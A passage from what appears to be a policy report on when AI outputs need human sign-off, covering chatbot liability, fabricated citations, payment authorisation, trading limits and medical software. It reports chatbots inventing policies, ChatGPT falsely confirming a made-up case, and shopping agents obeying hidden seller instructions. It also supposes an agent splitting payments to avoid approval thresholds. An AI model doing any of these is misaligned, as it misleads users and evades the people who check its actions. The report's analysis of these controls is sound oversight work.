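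DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision like the Canadian and German ones as of June. But California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or partly the claimant's fault.

For commitments, lawyers also consider apparent authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this rule to chatbots, so the test is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, regardless of what it was allowed to do. In one case, a chatbot with no power to give discounts produced a discount code. The order system rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The customer's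 case for reliance was weak because the rejection should have made them doubt the offer. A customer who accepted a 10% discount in the chat window would have a much stronger case.

### What replaces sign-off in live chat

Having a person approve every message in a live chat removes most of the reason for using a chatbot. To check an answer properly, the reviewer has to read the question, look up the policy and compare the answer with it, which takes about as long as answering the customer directly. The customer also has to wait for each approval. If approval takes three minutes per reply, a chat with eight replies adds 24 minutes of waiting.

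One alternative to signing off each live answer is to have the chatbot select from a set of approved answers instead of writing its own. Approving 300 answers at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, once, whereas signing off 5,000 live answers would take 83 hours a day. The chatbot can still select the wrong answer, and an approved answer becomes wrong when the policy changes, so each one needs an owner and a review date. Giving a chatbot accurate source material is a weaker safeguard, as the clinic's experience suggests, because the chatbot can still write something that isn't in the material.

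A company can also bar its chatbot from making commitments. In 2026 a BMW dealer in Toronto offered through its chatbot to buy back a customer's car for C$27,162.79. According to The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3*, an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the amount the customer owed as the amount the dealer would pay. The dealer honoured the offer after a journalist called, without a court order. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that the dealer now leaves such deals to people.

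The bar is most reliable when the company builds it into software outside the chatbot. A chatbot that can't reach the system that issues discount codes can't issue a valid one, whatever a customer types. A filter on the chatbot's wording is weaker. For example, the clinic's filter blocks the word for "specialist" but might let through "surgeons with the highest qualification in their field". Neither method would have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot described a refund policy without expressly promising anything.

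Other questions should go to a person, especially when the approved material doesn't cover them, when a lot of money is at stake or when the customer is about to act. For example, the case for transferring a customer who asks "Can I claim the discount later?" is stronger if they say they're booking tonight. If nobody is on duty, the chatbot should offer a reply the next morning instead of trying to answer.

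Checking a sample of a chatbot's answers measures the error rate, and it can also help customers who have already been misinformed, because the company has a record of everyone the chatbot has answered. If a reviewer finds an answer that gives customers 90 days to make a claim when they have only 60, she can search the logs for the same mistake and find the 140 customers who received it. She can then write to them before the 60 days are up, which a newspaper can't do for its readers. But the correction has to come quickly, and it would be too late for someone who had already bought a ticket because of a wrong answer.

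### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that switching between devices logged them out. When they asked the company's support service about it, an AI system replied in an email signed "Sam" that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). The story spread among programmers, some of whom reported cancelling their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologised on Reddit.

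These answers went out by email, so the arguments against sign-off in live chat don't apply. Few customers would have noticed an extra hour's wait. Reading every email might have cost too much, but the company could have used a program to compare each reply with its documents and hold any that stated a policy missing from them. A person would have needed to read only those replies.

The false explanation also hid the cause of the logouts, a bug, from the company. Complaints are one of the main ways companies learn of bugs, but customers who believed the explanation had no reason to report the problem again, and some had a reason to leave. A support system should pass on unfamiliar complaints even if it has a plausible answer, particularly when several arrive in the same week.

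The company later began labelling AI-written support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. It also refunded the user and said it used AI as a first filter for support emails. As with Apple's news summaries, a label would have shown that AI wrote the answer, but not that the answer was false.

### FINRA Rule 2210

American brokerage firms must already have a person approve some messages to customers. This requirement comes from Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates them. As FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains, the rule sorts written communications mainly by audience. A registered principal, a supervisor with the right qualification, must approve most promotional material for larger retail audiences before the firm uses it.

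| Communication | Audience | Approval before use | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days | Not required for every message; the firm trains staff and monitors | A reply about one customer's account |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail customers within 30 days | Required from a registered principal, with exceptions | A stock answer promoting a fund |
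| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Not required if the firm has suitable review procedures | A reply in a tool open only to pension funds |

The exceptions for retail communications cover posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. Firms may supervise these the same way as correspondence. All three kinds must be fair, balanced and not misleading.

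A chatbot's answers could fall in any row. In guidance from May 2024, FINRA said that the classification depends on the nature of the messages and the number of people receiving them. A reply written for one customer looks like correspondence, while a stock answer promoting a fund becomes a retail communication once it reaches more than 25 customers within 30 days. The rule can therefore be stricter for a carefully written stock answer than for one a chatbot has just generated. This is partly reasonable, because an error in a stock answer reaches everyone who gets it. But a chatbot can also make the same false claim to 1,000 customers, worded differently each time, and the guidance doesn't settle whether those messages count as one communication or 1,000.

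In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Firms would write their own procedures for deciding which kinds need approval, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message recommends an investment, who prepared it and whether similar messages have caused trouble before. A firm that didn't review everything in advance would have to train staff, monitor what went out and document both. FINRA gave the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the change.

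Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September. *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reports that a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to watch firms' use of AI and social media more closely. The proposal had not replaced the old rule by mid-November, when Legal 500's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns In Private Fund Marketing* (2026) still described Rule 2210 as requiring supervisory approval. Federal regulators approved an amendment in October, but it concerned projected investment returns.

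A principal's approval doesn't catch every problem. Firms must have a principal approve material before they file it with FINRA, but FINRA's figures show that between 2023 and 2025 its staff still found problems in 24% of the 4,501 items filed before use and 10% of the 172,898 filed after use. These figures don't show what share of problems principals catch, because nobody counted the bad drafts that principals stopped.

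New firms account for most of the failures in the first group. Of 1,295 items from firms in their first year of filing, 889 (69%) broke the rules. Without those 1,295 items, the failure rate falls to about 6%. The principals at those firms had the required qualification but may have had little practice applying this rule. That supports FINRA's plan to judge communications by risk and its decision to keep mandatory checks by its own staff of new firms' widely distributed material.

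### Consultants' reports and court filings

Professional work is much easier to sign off than live chat. A client pays a large fee for a single document, expects to wait for it and assumes that a qualified person takes responsibility for it.

In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the federal employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that it cited academic work that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a Robodebt case. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model and cut the list of references from 141 to 127. Deloitte also repaid the final instalment of its fee, which was about A$440,000 in total.

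Looking up 141 references at five minutes each would have taken just under 12 hours. At A$300 an hour, that would have cost about A$3,500, less than 1% of the fee. The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations, but Rudge argued that the recommendations could no longer be trusted. The department may be right, but a reader who finds one invented source can't tell which conclusions ever had real support. The client, like the Sun-Times with its supplement, didn't know what to check.

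Lawyers have repeatedly relied on false AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for filing a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material, which listed more than 1,000 by spring 2026. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, and not every court imposed a penalty. The count leaves out inventions that nobody noticed.

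Lawyers can't rely on their opponents to notice fabricated quotations. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and filed the result without reading it through. The other side hadn't spotted the fabrications either, and the court refused to award it costs partly for that reason. An editor who approves an article and then lets an AI tool rewrite it makes a similar mistake, because the editor knows only what the earlier draft said.

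The court said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't personally read and verified, whatever its source. California's SB 574 would put almost the same words into law. The version the State Senate passed in January 2026 would also require lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and to keep confidential information out of public AI systems. It would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

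The citation rule requires true sign-off, but only for documents filed in court. A letter advising a client to reject a settlement falls under the looser duty to take reasonable steps, although the client may lose far more by following bad advice than a judge would by reading a bad citation. A careful firm would have a lawyer sign off on both the letter and the filing.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

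Many companies put a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" under their chatbot's answers. Courts have given these warnings less weight than companies might hope, but they haven't ruled out that a warning could matter. The clinic in the Hamm case argued that consumers already know AI answers need checking, but the court found no evidence for this and thought that many people trust a machine more than a person. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers not to believe its answers. The Munich court, as Vetrugno notes, relied partly on the absence of any visible warning, so a clear one might have changed the argument.

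A warning did help the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court dismissed Walters's defamation claim, in part because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. But the journalist was using a general research tool and could check the claim against a lawsuit he already had, whereas a customer who asks an airline about its own refunds is already consulting the best source.

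A general warning has the same weakness as a label on an article, because it leaves the checking to the customer. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and checking each answer takes five minutes, a customer would spend more than four hours checking, on average, for each mistake she found. Most customers won't do that, and a chatbot is of little use to a company if customers have to check its answers.

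A specific warning can work. A customer who reads "I can't confirm refunds. Please check with an agent before you book" knows what to verify, when and with whom. If she follows the warning, she no longer relies on the chatbot, so its answer doesn't need sign-off. The company can find out whether customers follow it by counting how many book without contacting an agent. If most customers skip the agent, the warning hasn't prevented reliance, and the company should have the chatbot transfer those questions to a person.

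The argument for a disclaimer is weakest in paid professional work. A consultant's client is paying for someone to check the sources, so a notice that nobody has checked them is a poor substitute.

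## Financial transactions

A financial transaction moves money or commits someone to pay it. Examples include a claim payout, an agent's purchase of running shoes and an order to buy shares. The category excludes refusing credit, which is a decision about a person, and promising a refund, which falls under customer reliance. Limits are easier to enforce on transactions than on most other outputs because a program can read the amount and, usually, the named recipient.

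### Consent, internal control and execution

People use "approval" for three different acts. Suppose a housing association owes a roofer £6,000. A manager checks the finished roof against the invoice and clears the invoice for payment, which is an internal control. A finance officer logs in to the bank and authorises the transfer, which gives the account holder's consent. The bank then moves the money, which is execution.

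Any of these can fail even when the others succeed. If the manager never looked at the roof, the bank still has valid consent. If a thief used the finance officer's password, the association never agreed to the transfer, even if the manager's check was excellent.

An agent that only drafts the transfer doesn't change who performs the three acts, but one that holds the bank login can give the association's consent by itself, even if the association's policy requires a manager to approve first. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, warn that companies may need to redesign controls that assume a person clicks "approve". For example, many companies bar whoever enters a payment from approving it. If an agent enters payments under a clerk's login and approves them under a manager's, the records will show that two people were involved, even though one program did both steps.

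How much checking a payment needs also depends on the payment method, because some payments are easier to reverse than others. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and a British bank must refund a Direct Debit taken in error. An instant bank transfer arrives within seconds, and the sender may get the money back only if the recipient agrees to return it.

### Strong customer authentication

EU payment law has one of the strictest sign-off requirements in everyday use. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks must generally apply strong customer authentication for online payments. Customers prove their identity with at least two of the following: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

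For an online payment, the bank must tie the payer's approval to a specific amount and payee. Her banking app might show "€240 to Dupont Plumbing", and her fingerprint then produces a code that works only for that payment. Unlike an editor's approval of an article, her approval stops working if anyone changes what she approved, for example if malware swaps in another account number.

Under the rule, banks may skip authentication for some small payments, for payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. The rule does not cover payments that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly phone bill.

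The law firm Ashurst takes the view that an agent's payment on someone's behalf requires strong customer authentication in the EU and the UK. Companies that build shopping agents may be tempted to rely on the last of these exceptions, because an agent can't supply its user's fingerprint when it buys something while the user is away.

### The new EU payment rules

The EU is about to replace PSD2, mostly with a directly binding Payment Services Regulation. The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026) in May, still ties the authentication of an online payment to one amount and one payee. It exempts payments that the payee starts, but only if they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". A customer who sets up such an arrangement online, with her payment provider involved, must authenticate when she does so. She must also authenticate to raise her spending limit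 online, which stops a thief or an AI agent from quietly raising the limit before spending. According to A&O Shearman's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*, the new rules oblige providers to offer such limits.

*An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026), a note by a payments practitioner, applies the October version of the text to agents and argues that their purchases aren't merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). If a customer tells her agent "buy me this", she, not the merchant, has triggered the payment. The exception also requires her to have authorised the merchant, but she has normally authorised only the agent. *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* (Grabowski and Costea, 2026) also concludes that agent payments aren't merchant-initiated.

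If that reading is right, a user can't authenticate before going to bed to cover what her agent buys overnight, because the shop and price haven't been chosen yet and there is nothing specific to tie her approval to. The agent would have to wake her, keep to payments that qualify for an exemption, or use merchants she has already authorised directly. Berryman accepts the third option.

Grabowski and Costea want the AI Act to list agent payments as a high-risk use, but even then Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to approve each purchase.

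The regulation is not yet law. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so PSD2 will govern agents' payments until at least late 2028.

According to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), a post by a payments company with an interest in the outcome, a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the current rulebook assumes a person approves each transaction, which does not fit payments made by AI agents. The government plans to consult on a framework covering who is liable when agents pay. In November the FCA published guidance on agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the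 FCA's main concern is agents that start moving money, borrowing or investing at speed and scale.

Banks have less responsibility under American law. A consumer who gives an agent her bank credentials has generally authorised its transfers, even ones she never intended, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. She can more easily dispute a credit card purchase if the goods aren't what she agreed to, and the merchant usually bears that loss. It is not yet settled what the company that runs the agent owes her.

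### How an agent pays under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to an industry standards body, the FIDO Alliance (2026), which began work in April on standards that draw on it. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out what happens when the user is present. If she wants a pair of running shoes, the steps are roughly these:

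1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent picks one of her payment methods from the company that holds them, such as a digital wallet.
3. A separate screen shows her the purchase. She approves it, for example with her fingerprint, and the software signs one mandate for the shop and another for the payment companies.
4. The wallet company checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
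5. The shop compares its mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same cart.
6. The shop and the processor send signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the shop's record. If the shop raises the price after the buyer approves, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

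The screen in step 3 is the most important safeguard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model to run the screen and treats the agent as a potential attacker. If the agent wrote the confirmation message, it could describe a $190 pair of shoes as a $90 pair, and she would approve the purchase without knowing the real price.

AP2 also lets the agent buy later, while the user is away. The agent must first repeat the task back to her. She then signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished cart. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. When the tickets go on sale, the agent assembles the order and signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check that the order meets her conditions. If the shop is unsure, it can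 refuse to proceed until she returns to confirm.

In the first case she has signed off a purchase, but in the second she has approved only a rule, which is system approval. Software can check the $1,000 limit exactly, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if someone has listed the acceptable seats. Otherwise the agent decides what counts as close.

A buyer who approves an agent's spending conditions in advance also agrees to the worst purchase that meets them. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a sample that lets an agent spend up to $200 at one demonstration shop within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent spends $199. If the buyer wanted $90 shoes and set the limit at $200 to be safe, the $199 purchase was still within her instructions.

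Even a simple spending limit can be coded incorrectly. The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and the sample writes $200 as 20000. But another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A developer who followed that example and read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times the intended amount. Someone should test a limit by trying to exceed it before an agent gets access to real money.

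### Confirmation in consumer products

In November 2025, Google and Amazon each introduced a way to buy a product automatically once its price falls. Google's version notifies the shopper and asks her to confirm the purchase and shipping details before it buys. Amazon's version orders without asking when the price reaches the shopper's target, then gives her 24 hours to cancel. Amazon's approach is reasonable for headphones, since she can cancel without loss if she reads the notification, but it would be much less suitable for a non-refundable flight.

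The card networks concentrate on proving who authorised the agent. According to Mondaq, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. A company could apparently meet these requirements with limits set in advance. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) writes that Mastercard lets only registered agents pay and is developing a way to trace each action to the consumer's explicit authorisation. Birch points out that registration doesn't by itself prove whom an agent acts for or what that person authorised.

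Some companies keep the agent out of the approval step. In September 2026, GoCardless processed a live donation to the British food bank charity Trussell that a donor arranged by chatting with an agent. The company's *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026) explains that the donor enters and confirms her bank details in a secure form inside the chat, and the agent learns only that she has confirmed. She approves a one-off payment in her own banking app. For a monthly Direct Debit, her one confirmation covers every later collection, as it would without an agent.

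Consumers still seem to want the final say on purchases. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) cites a survey in which half of Americans had used AI to help with a retail purchase, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. But use is growing quickly. According to Birch, Meta said in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged more than $200.

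### Algorithmic trading

Financial firms stopped requiring human sign-off on every trade long before AI agents existed. In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price and size of each order, and it may place thousands of orders in a second. Regulators responded by requiring limits that apply automatically.

In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

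The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require a person designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, and alerts must follow within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch a strategy off until a designated employee turns it back on.

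Exceptions still need human sign-off. If a limit blocks an order that an EU firm still wants to place, the risk management team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so staff spend their time on a few unusual orders. Companies that automate ordinary payments seem to be moving the same way. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives describe software that acts within limits set by people and passes transactions outside those limits to staff.

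A warning that a person can dismiss is a much weaker control than a block. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader could override a pop-up alert for the rest without reading all its warnings, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

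### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, had limits but nothing to enforce them. Before trading on 1 August, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. On the eighth server, the setting switched that function back on, and it kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had been filled.

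The market opened at 9:30. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The company lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and the SEC's first case under it ended with a $12 million penalty for Knight. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

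Staff could not have approved individual orders at that speed. Sign-off would have been useful before trading began, when a second technician could have compared the eight servers in a few minutes. Knight had no written procedure requiring that check. Once trading began, its staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which reactivated the old function there too. People who can stop a system also need a way to do so before they have worked out what is wrong.

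### Limits on single payments and on totals

Knight's trades were mostly small, and the damage came from their number. The same can happen with a company's payments. Suppose an agent pays suppliers and needs a person's approval for any payment above $1,000. An attacker who has hijacked it sends twelve payments of $900, and $10,800 leaves the account without anyone's approval. The agent could also split payments this way without an attacker, if it has learned that only large invoices get delayed.

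Lowering the limit to $500 would catch these payments, but staff would have to approve many ordinary ones, and the attacker could switch to $450 payments. A limit on the daily total works better. If the agent normally spends about $1,200 a day, the company can require approval for any payment that would take the day's total above $2,000. On most days this rule wouldn't delay any payments, but it would hold the attacker's third $900 payment for approval.

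The details of the total matter, as the same twelve payments show.

| Rule | Paid without approval |
|---|---|
| Approval above $1,000 per payment | $10,800 |
| Also a $2,000 total per calendar day | $1,800 |
| Same total, but six payments fall on each side of midnight | $3,600 |
| $2,000 total over any 24 hours, however the payments fall around midnight | $1,800 |
| $2,000 total per agent, with three agents making four payments each | $5,400 |

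The limit on total payments should therefore apply to any 24-hour period and to all the company's agents combined. A thief could still take up to $2,000 a day, or $60,000 in a month, so the company also needs a monthly limit and should require a person to approve the first payment to any new recipient.

European banks already use a version of this. PSD2's technical standards let them skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until those payments total about €100 or there have been five in a row. AP2 similarly allows a budget to cover repeated payments under one mandate. Whoever checks that budget has to add up everything the agent has already spent, and an agent with two wallets could have a full budget in each. Under AP2, agents are also supposed to present a second open mandate only after a merchant or payment company has rejected the first. Since a hijacked agent may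 ignore that rule, the companies that release the money should enforce it too.

### The Arup fraud

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

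Someone with the authority to refuse those transfers approved every one of them. Strong customer authentication wouldn't have helped, because it confirms that the right person wants to send a given amount to a given account, and the employee did want to send the money. The employee was deceived about the reason for paying, which no bank's approval screen shows.

A second approver would have helped only by checking something other than the video call, because a colleague who joined the same call would have been deceived too. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would have taken minutes and exposed the fraud, because the fraudsters didn't control that phone. A daily transfer limit could have forced such a call after the first transfer or two, provided the employee couldn't raise the limit alone.

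Victims of this kind of fraud may not get a refund. New EU rules will require payment providers to reimburse consumers when a fraudster impersonates the provider, according to The Paypers. That rule would not cover a company that paid a fake finance director.

### Experiments with agents that spend

Researchers and companies have tested agents with real or simulated money. In Project Vend, published in June 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and for a time told them to send payments to an account it had made up.

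A spending limit would have caught none of this, because each loss was small and most came from selling too cheaply. In a second phase, published that December, newer models mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had also added a manager, itself a version of Claude, to supervise the shopkeeper. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs also favoured a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

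Trading produced larger losses. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks, with nobody approving their orders. Two made money, the better one gaining about 22%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%. One short run can't show whether these results came from skill or luck. The experiment did have one sensible control, since no model could lose more than the money in its account.

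Magentic Marketplace, published by Microsoft Research in November 2025, simulated 100 customers' AI agents buying from 300 businesses' agents. When a dishonest business hid instructions in its messages, customers' agents running on three of the models tested, including GPT-4o, sent it all their payments. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Many agents also took the first acceptable offer without comparing it properly with others.

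GoCardless ran a more modest test before its live donation in 2026. Staff tried to confuse or deceive its agent in almost 400 conversations, for example by inventing emergencies or impersonating employees. The company reports that the agent refused or returned to the subject of donations. Even if the agent never failed, 400 attempts can only suggest a failure rate below about 0.75% against attackers no more skilled than GoCardless's staff. The secure form protects donors better, because the agent never receives their bank details and so can't reveal them.

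Developers have since replaced most of the models in the 2025 tests, but stronger models may make it harder for people to notice when an agent gets them a poor deal. In Project Deal, a later Anthropic experiment published in 2026, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting the employees along the way. In some runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better prices, but people with the weaker one didn't seem to notice that they had done worse.

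Asking each employee to confirm the purchase would probably not have changed that. A buyer who sees "folding bicycle, $65" can tell whether she wants the bicycle and can afford it, but she can't tell that another agent would have got it for $38. If the confirmation screen also showed what similar bicycles had sold for, she would have a reason to refuse.

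## Safety matters

A safety-related output is one where an error could injure or kill someone, such as a suggested drug dose, the calculations for a roof beam or a driverless car's decision to brake. The harm is often severe and permanent, but severity alone isn't enough to determine which outputs need sign-off, because some take effect before anyone could read them.

The most dangerous AI outputs often leave no time for sign-off, because machines that move fast or release a lot of energy do harm quickly. An error in a radiotherapy plan could kill someone, but a hospital physicist can spend an hour checking the plan before the first dose. An error in a car's decision to brake could also kill someone, and a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 190 feet in two seconds, which is barely long enough for a person to look at a picture of the road and press a button. Holding the braking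 decision for approval would cause the crash that the approval was meant to prevent.

What a person can approve therefore depends on when she can act.

| When a person can act | Example | What she can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Before a professional follows advice | A suggested antibiotic | The treatment of one patient |
| Before anyone builds or uses a design | Load calculations for a footbridge | The finished design |
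| Only before the system starts running | Braking, or firing at an incoming missile | The system, and limits on where and when it runs |

An automatic insulin pump may adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Nobody can approve each adjustment, but a doctor can approve the patient's settings before the pump starts.

### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress made an exception in 2016 for some software that advises health professionals. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it last revised on 29 January, the FDA explains how it interprets the exception's four criteria. The software must:

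1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors
2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines
3. support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it
4. let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by disclosing what the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and which facts about the patient are missing. A tool that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it identifies the guideline it follows and shows how the patient's record matches. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails if it doesn't show which facts the suggestion is based on, even if the doctor has plenty of time to review it.

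The FDA also regulates software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician probably won't have time to review the software's reasoning. The FDA also reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act fast. It doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from her weight, smoking history and test results. If the same tool predicts that risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. Alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are devices too, as is software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre.

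The test in effect decides which control protects the patient. The law relies on the clinician's sign-off if she can check the advice. If she can't, the FDA oversees the software itself, often through system approval, meaning a review before the software goes on sale. This division is sensible because a sepsis alarm would be useless if it had to wait for a doctor's analysis.

The boundary is vague, however, because the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is time-critical, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. Choosing an antibiotic isn't usually an emergency, but a doctor who sees 20 patients in an hour has only three minutes for each. A developer could describe its tool as suitable for unhurried decisions and sell it to a hospital where doctors have to decide quickly.

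The FDA also relaxed its approach in January. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), it will no longer enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The tool that predicts future heart attacks benefits from this policy. Adding bad options to a list would not help anyone, but a doctor who sees only one option has to think of the alternatives herself, so the software should at least show what it ruled out and why.

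When an AI system writes text, its explanation may not describe how it actually reached its answer. A doctor can still check whether the guideline and the patient's record support the recommendation, which matters more for the patient than how the system produced it. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI and monitor them after sale. It is a separate question whether clinicians actually review the recommendations or let an AI system mislead them.

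### The MASAI trial

Software that reads mammograms fails the FDA's first criterion because it analyses images. Research on this software has produced some of the best evidence on how many people need to sign off an output. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women.

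Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual two readers without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with a score of 9 or below, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of scans. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to finish their own reading before switching on marks that showed where the software had found something suspicious.

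In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later added the cancers that screening had missed. Most of these are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
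| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and caused only seven more false alarms. If each reading took a minute, radiologists would have saved about 800 hours.

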